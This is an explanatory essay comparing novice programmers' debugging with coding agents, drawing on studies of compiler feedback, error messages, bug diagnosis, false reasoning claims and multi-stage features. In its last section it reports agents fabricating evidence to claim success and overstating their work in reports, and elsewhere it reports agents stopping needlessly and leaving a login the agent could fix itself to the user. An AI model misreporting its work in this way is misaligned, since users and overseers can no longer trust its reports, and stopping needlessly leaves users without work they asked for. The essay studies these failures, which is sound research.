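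*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, January 2026) compared 16 models with and without access to a compiler. The models had between 135 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so most were much smaller than the leading ones. Each had to write 699 short programs in C. Without the compiler, a model had one attempt at each program. With it, the model received the error message if the program failed to compile and could try again, up to five attempts in all.

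The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. On the tasks where compiler access helped most, errors from undefined references, such as calls to functions that don't exist, fell by 87%, and syntax errors fell by 75%. The messages for these errors usually point to something specific to fix. Errors from writing in the wrong language, often Python, fell by only 44%. A C compiler given a Python program reports a string of syntax errors, none of which identifies the real problem.

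Every retry came with an error message, so the design can't separate the effect of the message from that of the extra attempts, and the improvement doesn't show that the models understood the messages. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 had the largest gain, from 18.0% to 97.4%, but careful reading probably had little to do with it. Its output on the second attempt was almost entirely different from its first, so it was evidently not making small repairs.

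Programs that compiled weren't necessarily correct, either. Kjellberg and colleagues hand-checked all 16 models' programs for three tasks, 48 written with the compiler and 48 without. With the compiler, the number of incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but the number of fully correct ones changed little. The compiler mostly turned programs that didn't work at all into ones that partly worked.

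*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models repaired their own code. They fixed about 77% of errors involving undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of cases where the program ran but gave a wrong answer. The study attributes this to how little the error message reveals when an answer is wrong. That may be part of the reason, but faulty logic is also harder to fix than a misspelled name. On a second set of problems, which were shorter, models fixed about 63% of the wrong answers, which suggests that problem difficulty matters too.

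Current models also benefit from specific feedback. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (November 2026), agents repaired code that broke set rules, with or without findings from an external check. The findings raised the repair rate from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku, from 46% to 90% for Claude Sonnet and from 45% to 93% for Claude Fable. Gains this large are hard to explain unless the agents used the findings. Without them, even a strong model can miss more than half of such problems.

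Sometimes an agent has no error message to read because it didn't compile the code after changing it. *Trellis* (2026) tested three recent models with downloadable weights and examined attempts that ended with compiler errors still in the code. In 17% to 38% of these attempts, the agent had introduced an error and then never compiled that file again. In a log of edits, this could look like ignoring a message, but it is much easier to fix because the scaffold can run the compiler after every edit.

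### How often misreading ruins a run

Outright misreading seems to be an uncommon cause of failure. Of the decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 models, 4.4% were misreadings and 4.1% were ignored signals.

But Zhao and colleagues also report that the agent responded to at least one error signal before lock-in in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones, though signals appeared about equally often in both (74% and 72%). The 92% must refer to successful runs that had a signal, since only 74% did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on acting on a signal than on receiving one, and recommend designing agents to stop and check when a signal appears.

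These figures don't show that responding causes success, though the advice may still be good. A response can count at any point in a successful run, because such a run never locks in, but in a failed run it counts only if it comes before lock-in. Many signals in failed runs probably come too late for a response to count, since the median first visible sign of failure came about four steps after the median lock-in.

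The timing of the first signal could alone explain the whole difference. Suppose agents are equally responsive in both groups, but the first signal comes after lock-in in 60% of the failed runs with a signal. Agents can then respond in time in only the other 40%. If they do so in 92% of those runs, the overall rate is 0.92 × 40%, or about 37%, which matches the figure Zhao and colleagues found. The true share of late signals may be lower, in which case differences in responsiveness would explain some of the gap.

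The labels are also somewhat circular, because a run in which the agent responds to a signal and the response works has a good chance of ending up in the successful group. Some signals are also easier to act on than others. A message that names a missing file nearly states the fix, while a message about a failed calculation may not. To test whether responding helps, researchers could restart the same run just after a signal, several times with an instruction to investigate it and several times without.

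The 4.4% figure for misread output depends heavily on definitions, as one of the examples shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` and control who could use it. It began its first command with `sudo`, which runs another command with administrator rights. The system returned `sudo: not found`, which means that `sudo` wasn't installed, but the agent took the message to mean that it lacked administrator rights.

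Its next command was:

```
mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research
```

The first half of the command creates the folder, and the second half runs only if the first succeeds. The command again returned `sudo: not found`. Since the system had tried to find `sudo`, it must already have created the folder. But the agent concluded that it wasn't allowed to create the folder, and eventually created one somewhere else. Its final check showed that the new folder was in the administrator's home directory and belonged to the administrator, which suggests that the agent had been running as the administrator all along.

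Zhao and colleagues classify this as a false premise because the agent acted on an unverified assumption about its rights. But their definition of misread output includes misinterpreting an error message, which the agent also did. It arguably ignored a signal too, since the second reply contradicted its assumption. Other researchers might reasonably classify such cases differently, and moving one in seven of the false premises to misread output would double the 4.4%.

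It is also unclear from the example whether Gemini 2.5 Pro misunderstood the message or drew a false conclusion from it. The model could almost certainly have explained `sudo: not found` correctly if asked, which makes it less like the student who didn't know what a function body was and more like a learner with fragile knowledge. A simple test would be to ask the model to explain the message before it continues. If it explains the message correctly and still looks for another folder, the problem isn't that it misunderstood the wording.

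A successful repair doesn't prove that the agent understood the error message. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) found that a useful repair can come with a false explanation of the problem.

### Too much obedience

Some agents fail because they follow an error message too closely. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studies messages from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Many of these servers are built on older services for human developers, and their error messages are written for developers too. A developer who reads "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" can type the command in a terminal, but an agent that can only call the server's tools can't run it.

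Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers and found that 949 recommended a next step. About half of those steps were right only under conditions the server couldn't check, such as the caller having a terminal. For credential errors, 62 of 67 recommended steps involved a terminal command, a web page or a change of settings.

In September 2026, Xu and Wu tested five OpenAI models on simulated services. They ran each task up to a certain tool call, made the call fail, saved that state and restarted the agent from it with different error messages. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than comparing successful and failed runs, because only the message changed.

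In one group of 24 scenarios, the agent's login had expired. The agent had a login tool, and to recover it had to log in again with credentials from earlier in the conversation and repeat the call. One version of the error message gave only the cause, that there was no authenticated session. Another also gave the terminal command.

| Model | Recovered, cause only | Recovered, cause and command | Loss in percentage points |
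|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 69 |
| Average | 82% | 45% | 37 |

The agents recovered less often when the message included the command than when it said only "Operation failed." With that shorter message, they recovered 61% of the time on average.

The extra sentence did harm only because the agents read it and gave it weight. An agent that overlooked it would have done just as well as one that never received it, so the problem isn't poor reading. GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, mostly stopped work when it saw the command. In 48 of its 68 unrecovered trials, it left the repair to the user, for example by asking the user to sign in or pointing to the command. The message still gave the cause, so the model didn't need better information about the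 problem.

Adding an instruction did not in itself make the agents less likely to recover. When the added sentence was "Please re-authorize to continue.", which they could do themselves, they recovered 84% of the time. Naming the login tool gave the same result. Xu and Wu also had GPT-6 Luna delete the recommended step from each message before the agent saw it. For messages that had contained the terminal command, this brought the average recovery rate back to 82%.

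They call the fault "literal compliance" and suggest that newer models give written instructions more weight. They cite OpenAI guidance that describes GPT-6 Astra as more tentative and more likely to come back for review before the work is finished. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that the fault grows with capability comes from five models made by one company. Some users may also want the agent to stop. If a person is there to sign in, asking causes little delay, and some people would rather be asked before an agent logs in for them.

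The results for rate limits, which restrict how often a program may call a service, are harder to interpret. Agents recovered in only 6% of trials when the message was "Wait before retrying.", but in 88% when it also named the call to repeat. The agents had no clock and no way to wait, so an agent that stopped was arguably following the instruction as well as it could. The simulated service also accepted a second call immediately, which a real one might not. With "Operation failed.", agents recovered in 59% of trials, presumably because they didn't know about the limit and tried again.

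The wording of the error message hardly mattered when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument or text where the tool needed a number. Whatever advice the message contained, the recovery rate stayed within four percentage points of the rate for "Operation failed." The agents could see what was wrong by looking at the call, so they didn't need to trust the message.

A coding agent usually has a terminal and could try to run the command, so the drop to 45% may not apply to it. It could still face the same problem when a message recommends something it can't do, such as clicking a button on a web page.

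The closest parallel among students is the one who typed `name` because DrRacket expected a name. Both the student and GPT-6 Astra treated the message as an instruction and missed an available repair. The student probably didn't know enough about the language to question the message, but GPT-6 Astra knew what to do, since it logged in and finished the task three times out of four without the terminal command.

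## Finding a bug and understanding it

Studies of novices predict fairly clearly that finding the bug is the hard part of debugging and that the fix usually follows. This prediction fits recent coding agents well if finding a bug means working out its cause. Opening the right file isn't enough, because agents often do that and still fail.

### What students find and what they fix

For *Debugging: Finding, Fixing and Flailing* (2008), Fitzgerald, Lewandowski and colleagues watched 21 students on a second programming course write one program and debug another. The students found 70% of the bugs and fixed 97% of the ones they found, so more than 90% of the bugs left unfixed were ones they had never found.

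Six of the seven researchers also wrote the study by Zander and colleagues, and both studies had 21 students at seven universities. These were probably the same students, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Arithmetic errors and wrong loop conditions gave the students the most trouble. Most of the good debuggers were also good programmers for their level, but some good programmers were bad at debugging, so being able to write code evidently wasn't enough to find what was wrong with it. In *Debugging From the Student Perspective*, students at several institutions also reported that finding bugs was harder than fixing them, and the researchers concluded that students were poor at hypothesizing about what caused the bugs.

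Robins and colleagues also report from earlier research that correcting a bug is easier than diagnosing it, at least in simple programs that don't need a large redesign. In programs this simple, finding the faulty line and understanding the fault are almost the same thing. A student who notices that the averaging loop starts at 1 has very little left to work out. Some students in Zander and colleagues' study found errors because the code "just didn't look right", which takes even less understanding and works best when there isn't much code to look at.

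### Agents that have to find the bug themselves

Most benchmarks for coding agents start with a bug report, so they leave out much of what students find difficult. In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead told the agent only which part of an application to examine. One request was "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership." They used 200 real bugs from 200 open-source web applications, and gave the agent the code, a running copy of the application and a browser. Each bug appeared only after a series of user actions, and another agent repeated those actions to check the repair. When Yao and colleagues tried this check on the original bugs and the developers' fixes, it was right at least 99% of the time.

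The study tested 15 agents, all using 2026 models. Grok 4.6 did best, passing 59.0% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 56.5%. The study then used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge, from the trajectories of 14 agents, how far each run had got. The last column of the table is calculated from the averages in the middle column.

| Stage | Share of all runs | Share of runs that reached the previous stage |
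|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty feature | 75.4% | 75% |
| Recognised the faulty behaviour | 50.0% | 66% |
| Identified the root cause | 43.8% | 88% |
| Fixed the bug | 41.0% | 94% |
| Also kept nearby features working | 40.8% | over 99% |

The agents' results look a lot like the students'. Agents that had identified the cause fixed the bug 94% of the time, compared with 97% for students. Agents failed to fix the bug in 59% of all runs, and in 50% of all runs they failed before recognising that anything was wrong. Yao and colleagues call recognition the biggest bottleneck, and it is, by a small margin. Agents failed at recognition in 25.4% of all runs and never reached the right feature in 24.6%.

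An agent can see a bug's symptom and still miss the bug. In Focalboard, a project management tool, a board that one user shares with another should appear in the second user's sidebar. The program saved the new membership but never added the board to the sidebar. Seeing this takes nine steps and two accounts. Yao and colleagues inspected four agents on this task, and all four reached the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra went on to other bugs without comment. Claude Opus 5 decided the program was supposed to work this way because no existing test required the sidebar to change.

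To recognise a failure, an agent needs an idea of what should have happened. The students had an advantage here because they had already written a version of the same program.

Yao and colleagues also gave five of the agents a description of the bug. These agents had passed between 35.0% and 51.5% of the tasks without the description, and each passed 96.0% or 96.5% with it. They were almost equally good at fixing bugs and differed mainly in finding them, much as some of the students could program well but not debug.

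However, the descriptions revealed more than the symptom. The one for Focalboard told the agent that sharing a board should put it in the new member's default sidebar category, which is very nearly the root cause. This may explain why agents given a description fixed 96% of the bugs, while agents that recognised the faulty behaviour by themselves fixed it only 82% of the time (41.0% out of 50.0%), although the bugs they recognised were presumably easier than average. The gap may also arise because the two figures come from different groups of agents, or because GPT-5.6 Luna was generous in judging that an agent had recognised a bug. Still, the 96% is best read as the success rate of agents that start with a good part of the diagnosis.

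Three agents worked on the same 40 tasks with limits of 20, 40, 60 and 80 minutes. Their pass rates rose up to 40 minutes and then stopped rising, though with so few tasks the differences could be chance. The benchmark scores only one known bug per task, so an agent gets no credit for fixing other genuine bugs in the same feature. The pass rates therefore probably understate how many real problems the agents found.

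### Twelve small fixes that no agent made

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 19 agents, with models up to late 2025, on SWE-bench Verified. None solved the 12 tasks with very small reference patches, even though agents on this benchmark start with a bug report, which should have got them past the hardest part of debugging. Human annotators had estimated that four of these tasks would take less than 15 minutes and the other eight between 15 minutes and an hour.

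Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best-performing agents on each of 12 tasks. The best agent found the file that the developers had changed in all 12 cases and edited it in ten. In a separate count, ten of the 12 failures were errors of architectural judgement, meaning that the agent changed the wrong layer of the program or misjudged how far the change should reach. On one of the other two tasks, django-15098, the agent abandoned a correct fix. On the other, it didn't know the necessary commands in TeX, a typesetting language.

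The bugs weren't unusually hard to reproduce either. Two-thirds of the reports included code to reproduce the bug, compared with about a quarter of the reports for 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved.

One of the 12, matplotlib-23476, concerns figure resolution. Suppose a figure has a resolution of 100 dots per inch. On some high-resolution Mac screens, Matplotlib doubles this to 200 so that the figure displays properly, and keeps the original 100 in a separate variable. If the user then saves the figure object to a file, Matplotlib saves the 200. When the user loads the file, Matplotlib treats 200 as the original resolution and doubles it to 400. Saving and loading again gives 800.

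The developers fixed this with three lines that put the original value back before saving. The best agent spent 61 steps on the task. It found the right file and understood that the resolution was doubling, but it tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files in the code that handles screens. The doubling was there for a good reason, and the program went wrong only when it saved a value meant for one screen.

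The agent was like the student who knew that the averaging function returned the wrong number and adjusted the divisor. Both were working on the right program and could see a step that contributed to the wrong result, but neither had identified the root cause.

Some of the 12 failures may not be the agents' fault. If the 12 tasks are typical of the often-failed ones that OpenAI reviewed, about seven of them are flawed, and tasks that every agent fails may well be more likely to be flawed than typical ones. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) describes three SWE-bench tasks that all eight agents in the study failed because of faults in the benchmark. In two, the tests couldn't run properly, and in the third, the benchmark marked patches as failures even though they had passed every test.

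Agents also failed on many other tasks after finding the right files. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents with models from 2024 and 2025. In failed runs, 72% to 81% of the patches still changed every file that the reference patch changed.

One example is django-11964, a bug in Django's feature for limiting a database field to a fixed list of choices. After a programmer created a record, the field returned a value of an unexpected type. The agents SWE-agent and OpenHands both reproduced the bug. SWE-agent then tried to change how Django builds the list of choices, and OpenHands changed how it queries the database and checks values. A third agent, Prometheus, solved the task by changing how a choice converts to text and how number fields handle choices. All three had seen the symptom, but it didn't show which layer of Django was responsible.

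### Locating a file and identifying a cause

In Yao and colleagues' study, agents that had found the cause of a bug nearly always fixed it. This seems to conflict with the results on the 12 unsolved tasks, where the best agents found the right file every time but never fixed the bug.

The conflict disappears if locating a file and identifying a cause are counted separately. Yao and colleagues would have marked the Matplotlib run as a failure to identify the root cause, not a failure to repair it. Some of their own cases are very similar. In SearXNG, a search engine, GLM 5.3 Flash detected that ampersands in search suggestions were garbled but attributed this to the code that prepares the query in the browser. The actual cause was how the server prepared the text for display.

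So the prediction from the student research still holds if finding a bug includes understanding it. The distinction between locating a bug and understanding it was unnecessary in the student figures because the programs were short. In a project with thousands of files, an agent can open the right file and still have most of the diagnosis left to do.

It is less clear how often agents fail at this point. In Yao and colleagues' study, agents failed to identify the cause in 12% of the runs in which they recognised the faulty behaviour. The proportion is much higher among the 12 unsolved tasks, but Mehtiyev and Assunção selected those tasks because every agent had failed them, and the tasks make up only 2.4% of the benchmark.

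The 94% repair rate also partly reflects how Yao and colleagues counted. GPT-5.6 Luna read each whole run, including any patch, to judge whether the agent had identified the cause. A correct patch is strong evidence that it had, so an agent that fixed a bug by luck could easily get credit for understanding it. This would make understanding and repair look more closely connected than they are.

Agents also sometimes understand a bug but fail to fix it. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, in which the setting for ignoring certain files had no effect when Pylint searched through folders. SWE-agent and Prometheus both worked out that Pylint applied the setting too late. SWE-agent's first repair made Pylint ignore every file, because the function it had changed couldn't read the settings. Prometheus hit a limit while it was still investigating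 how the settings worked. Neither agent produced a working fix, though both used models from 2025 at the latest.

### Fragile knowledge

Education researchers have an explanation for why a learner who seems to know enough still gets something wrong. In 1986, David Perkins and Fay Martin described knowledge that a student has but fails to use as fragile. According to Robins and colleagues, it can be missing, inert or misplaced. All three could produce a bug in the averaging function:

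- Missing knowledge is something the student has forgotten, such as the fact that Python counts positions from zero.
- Inert knowledge is something the student has learned but doesn't use. The student could state the rule in an exam but doesn't think of it while writing the loop.
- Misplaced knowledge is something the student uses where it doesn't belong. The student remembers that counting starts at zero and therefore divides by one less than the number of marks.

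"Missing" is a slightly awkward fit, since it isn't obvious that a student still has knowledge they have forgotten. Perkins and Martin answered that a hint can often bring it back. For example, a teacher might ask which position the first mark is in. The question contains no new information, so a student who then corrects the loop already had the knowledge, while one who has to be given the answer probably didn't.

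Strategies can be fragile too, as with the students who know how to trace code but don't. Two agents similarly had a browser for testing but rarely used it unless told to. Yao and colleagues normally told the agents to test each application in the browser like a real user, and both did so on all 200 tasks. When the instruction was removed but the browser was still available, GPT-5.6 Luna used the browser on 2 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. GLM 5.3's pass rate was 43.5% with the instruction and 31.5% without it, while GPT-5.6 Luna's was 42.0% with it and 39.5% without it.

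Both models could operate a browser, but neither did so without a reminder, which is close to what Perkins and Martin meant by inert knowledge. But a student who doesn't trace code may be avoiding tedium or may not see the point, whereas the agents may have learned in training that reading code and sending requests is usually enough, and for GPT-5.6 Luna it was nearly enough.

### False claims in agents' reasoning

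Fragile knowledge is hard to study in agents because researchers need to know what the agent believed. The best evidence so far comes from what agents write while they work. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, an October 2026 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, covers 400 runs on SWE-bench Pro. The agents used four models with downloadable weights, released between December 2025 and September 2026. Wang and colleagues couldn't include commercial models because companies usually hide their full reasoning.

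GPT-5.6 Luna divided the reasoning into 76,537 checkable claims (191 per run), such as what a function returns or what the task requires. An agent built on the same model then compared each claim with the original code, the task description and any library documentation, and judged 11.2% to be false. The researchers checked a sample of these judgements and agreed with 86.3%, which lowers the estimate to 9.6%. They didn't look for false claims that the agent had missed, so the true rate could be higher.

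The table gives the results for the three main types of claim. The error rates are the checking agent's own, so they correspond to the 11.2%. The last column breaks down by type the claims that Wang and colleagues linked to a defect in a failed patch.

| Subject of the claim | Share of all claims | Judged false | Share of claims linked to a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the existing code behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% | 37.9% |
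| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% | 33.5% |
| How a possible fix would work | 22.0% | 14.7% | 27.5% |

Agents understood the task better than the code. This is unsurprising because the task description states most of the requirements, while an agent has usually read only part of the code and must infer the rest. To make a claim about a fix, it has to predict how code that doesn't exist yet will behave.

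The agents named the wrong thing, or something that didn't exist, in only 11.3% of the false claims that the researchers confirmed. In 53.3%, they named the right thing but misdescribed what it did. In one task, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a function to check the settings for Redis, a database, and claimed that the program would call it automatically. The program called such functions only for the top-level sections of its settings, so it never called the new one and went on accepting invalid settings.

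Novices have a comparable difficulty. Robins and colleagues cite a study of beginners at Yale, which concluded that misunderstandings of individual language features cause less trouble than people generally believe, and that many bugs arise when students try to put the pieces of a program together. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.2 could write the function but made a mistake about how the rest of the program would use it.

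Counting false claims is a poor way to spot a failing run, because most false claims did no harm. They occurred in 96.7% of the successful runs, and the two runs with the most false claims, 128 each, both succeeded. Sometimes the agent discovered the mistake later, and sometimes the patch didn't depend on it. Newer models also made more false claims than older ones while solving more tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 64 of the 100 tasks, compared with 43 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but made 60% more false claims because it made about twice as many claims.

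To find the harmful false claims, Wang and colleagues took each of the 188 failed runs and wrote an edit that made its patch pass the tests. They then searched the run's reasoning for false claims connected with what the edit had to change. They found at least one such claim in 127 runs (68%) and 182 in total, only about one in 26 of the false claims in those runs.

False claims about the requirements were unusually likely to be linked to a defect. They made up about 16% of all false claims but a third of the linked ones, while claims about existing code made up about 53% of all false claims and 38% of the linked ones. If failed runs contain the same mix of false claims as other runs, a mistake about the requirements was roughly three times as likely to end up in the patch as a mistake about existing code. Perhaps agents have more chances to discover mistakes about the code, because running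 it can reveal them, while tests may never check a misread requirement.

The remaining 61 failed runs contained no such claim. In some, the agent reasoned correctly but made a mistake while editing, such as importing a function from a new file but never adding the function to that file. Others may have failed because of flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, many because the tests enforce details that the task description doesn't mention.

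When Wang and colleagues corrected these claims one at a time, the agents repaired the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, and the two newest models did so every time. Like the students, the agents could usually fix a fault once someone else had found it.

Correcting every linked claim at once solved the whole task in only 22 of the 188 failed runs. In the runs with linked claims, the changes connected with those claims made up on average only about 40% of the lines that the patch still needed. The students' 97% is also a figure for single bugs. A student with a 68% chance of finding and fixing each of three independent bugs would fix all three only about 31% of the time.

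Wang and colleagues regard the repairs as proof that the false claims caused the defects, which seems a little too strong. The correction in effect told the agent what was wrong with its patch. A reviewer's comment about the same defect would probably have worked just as well, even if the agent had never written the false claim.

### Fragile knowledge, a missing fact or a guess

Wang and colleagues didn't investigate why the models made false claims. Their corrections can't show whether an agent lacked a fact or had it and failed to use it, because a correction provides the fact in either case.

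Some of the claims were obviously guesses. In a task from NodeBB, a program for running online forums, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It wrote in its reasoning, "Should system tags be case-sensitive? Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could still create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`.

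Calling this a guess doesn't explain why the agent made it. If the agent had already read the code that converts tags, its knowledge was inert, because it had the fact but failed to use it. If it had never opened that code, the knowledge was missing, and the agent guessed when it could have looked. This part of the question should be fairly easy to answer, because the trajectory would show which files the agent had opened.

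It is harder to tell why an agent gets a fact about a public library wrong, because the model may have learned the fact in training. One agent claimed that a library for Redis had a setting called `MaxConnIdleTime`, but the real name is `ConnMaxIdleTime`. The right words in the wrong order look like fragile knowledge, though a model could also produce such a name from the usual naming pattern without having seen the real one. A researcher could ask the model for the name 20 times, each in a new conversation. If it usually answered correctly, it had learned the name but failed to recall it during the task.

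A version of the teacher's hint would work for both kinds of fact. Researchers could stop a run just after the agent makes a false claim and ask it a neutral question, such as how the program stores tags. They would ask the question several times without letting the agent open files, then several times with its tools available.

| Explanation | Answers without tools | Answers with tools |
|---|---|---|
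| Fragile knowledge | Usually right | Usually right |
| Missing fact | Mostly wrong, or different each time | Usually right if the agent looks |
| Firm false belief | Wrong in the same way each time | Right only if the evidence changes its mind |

Many of the false claims about existing code probably come from missing facts, since agents see only part of a large project. That would make them more like the unchecked assumptions that Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 models than like a student's half-remembered syntax. A reminder may be enough for an agent with fragile knowledge, but an agent that is missing a fact has to read the code.

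The researchers would need to ask the same kinds of questions about true claims, because a question can make a model doubt a claim it had right. Suppose that questions led an agent to correct 60% of its false claims but abandon 10% of its true ones. An average run has about 18 false claims and 173 true ones. Questioning all of them would lead the agent to correct about 11 false claims and abandon about 17 true ones, so it would end up with more false beliefs than it started with.

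## Giving up, carrying on and claiming success

Some students stop working when a program goes wrong, while coding agents usually carry on and sometimes finish by reporting a success they never achieved. Part of this difference comes from the settings in which researchers observe students and agents.

### Stoppers and movers

Perkins's group, who described tinkering, sorted students by how they reacted to trouble. Stoppers disengaged. They "appear to abandon all hope of solving the problem on their own" (quoted by Robins and colleagues). Movers kept trying, but those who tinkered more or less at random were little more likely to succeed than the stoppers.

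Students who got frustrated or upset by errors were more likely to become stoppers. *Affective and Behavioral Predictors of Novice Programmer* (2009) adds that students who see a bug as a sign of their incompetence can become discouraged and give up. But frustration is too common to be the whole explanation. In *The Affective Experience of Novice Computer Programmers* (2017), 99 novices watched recordings of their faces and screens from a Python lesson and judged their feelings at 15-second intervals. Frustration was one of the most frequent feelings, along with engagement, confusion, boredom and curiosity.

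The evidence on confidence is ambiguous. Robins and colleagues describe a survey of an introductory course in which the best predictor of success was the grade a student expected to get. They take this to mean that students judged their own ability well, but expecting to do well may instead have kept students going.

A student can keep moving without making progress. Jadud retells the case of Fred, a student in the Perkins study whose BASIC program was supposed to draw a square of stars with any number of stars per side. His first version printed short rows of two or three stars. Fred changed one punctuation mark, which made BASIC jump to a fixed column before printing the next star. The output now looked a bit like two sides of a square, and Fred seemed to think he was getting closer. But the columns were the same distance apart whatever number the user entered, so this approach couldn't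 work for every size of square. Fred went on adjusting the same three lines.

### What agents do once a run is lost

Zhao and colleagues also found that agents with 2025 models stopped soon after lock-in in 18% of failed runs, after a median of two more steps, and carried on in the other 82%. Apart from the misdirected repairs and repeated attempts, 28% of failed runs consisted mostly of checks that could no longer change the outcome, and 15% mostly of claiming success on fabricated evidence.

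The 18% and the 82% don't correspond to stoppers and movers. A stopper knows something has gone wrong, whereas lock-in is visible only in hindsight. GPT-5 spent 16 steps building a website in the wrong folder without seeing an error, so it wasn't persevering through difficulty. An agent that stopped quickly may also have believed it had finished. Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that hit a time limit, which probably included some of the most persistent agents.

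Whether an agent gives up also depends on the setting. A student who stops can ask a teacher, but an agent on Terminal-Bench has nobody to ask. If it can't solve a task, it scores zero whether it admits failure, falsely claims success or keeps trying, so it loses nothing by carrying on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding tasks that test whether an agent can abstain. When a user is available, an agent may stop too readily. GPT-6 Astra usually left an expired login for the user to fix once the error message recommended a terminal command, although it could have logged in by itself and nothing suggests that frustration played a part.

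### Fabricated success

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent at some point used fake evidence to claim results or completion. This is higher than the 15% above because fabrication often accompanied another behaviour that took up more of the run. In 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in, and its median starting point was the lock-in step itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to a failure the agent can't recover from, rather than the cause of that failure.

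The timing doesn't establish this. Suppose an agent can't download a data file, so at step 20 it invents the data. It might have found another copy if it had kept looking, but it never looks again. Annotators would reasonably place lock-in at step 20, since recovery stopped being possible in practice there. The fabrication would then begin at lock-in, even though it caused the run to fail.

An agent can make a false report without fabricating anything. Suppose an agent "fixes" the averaging function by dividing by one less than the number of marks, then reports that the function works. If it says that all tests passed but never ran the function, it has fabricated its evidence. If it ran the function on 7, 6 and 8 and got 7, the evidence is real but the test was too weak. If it meant to run a better test but accidentally ran it on a different, correct copy of the file, it has made an honest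 error. The trajectory usually shows which of these happened, but not what the agent intended.

Much false reporting in ordinary use seems to overstate work the agent really did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a database with missing tables. It added code to create the tables and reported, without checking, that this ensured they would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent investigated only after the user complained, and found that its code discarded every database command because each one came after a comment.

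Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In a separate random sample of 435 work reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. One overconfident sentence in an otherwise accurate report was enough to count, so the 37% isn't a rate of fabrication.

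Yang and colleagues also cite a finding that inaccurate self-reports make up a growing share of the problems developers have with agents. The share could be growing because agents misreport their work more often or because other problems have become rarer.

The student studies have no comparable figures. Gale and Sentance's logs and Jadud's snapshots contain the students' programs but no reports of what the students had tested. Whalley and colleagues' students worked with a researcher in the room. At Indiana University, Jadud saw students submit work to an automatic checker that showed them how many tests their program passed. Many submitted 10 to 15 times and some more than 100 times, but a false claim of success would have been pointless because the checker had already tested the program.

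The closest thing to fabricated evidence in the student data is hard-coding, as in Frida's program for the volume of a box. But she may have thought the exercise required this, and she didn't claim to have tested the program. We don't know whether students fabricate evidence as often as agents do or hardly ever. To find out, a teacher could ask each student for a short note on which tests they ran and compare it with the log.

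### Building on broken code

Most benchmarks end after one task, so an agent never has to build on its own mistakes. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it does. The study took 73 features from the histories of 53 open-source projects and divided each into 2 to 10 stages, following the order developers built them in. In one example, the agent first writes a command that starts a job, then one that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and then extends both to accept files.

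The agent works in a single session and always builds on its own earlier code. At each stage it receives a description of the new behaviour and the exact names to use, and it has up to four hours. Hidden tests check the result, but the agent never receives the test results. At the end, another set of hidden tests checks the whole feature.

The October 2026 study covered ten agents, all using 2026 models. Nine ran in the Claude Code scaffold, and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex. The table shows results for five agents and the combined result for all ten. In the last two columns, which concern the agents' own tests, "hidden tests" means the hidden tests for the new behaviour.

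| Model | Passed first stage | Completed whole feature | Earlier errors left unnoticed | Stages where its own last test passed | Of those, passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 95.2% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% | 95.6% | 81.0% | 54.5% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 34.2% | 90.2% | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 23.3% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 49.6% |
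| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% | 96.6% | 62.4% | 41.5% |
| All ten | 62.7% | 28.5% | 94.9% | 73.8% | 52.7% |

Agents passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of stages that followed a failure. The gap is partly because weaker agents and harder features produce more failures throughout. But when Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%. Defects from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of later failures. Agents broke something that had worked much less often.

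In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Even after a repair, the whole feature seldom worked. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with it working.

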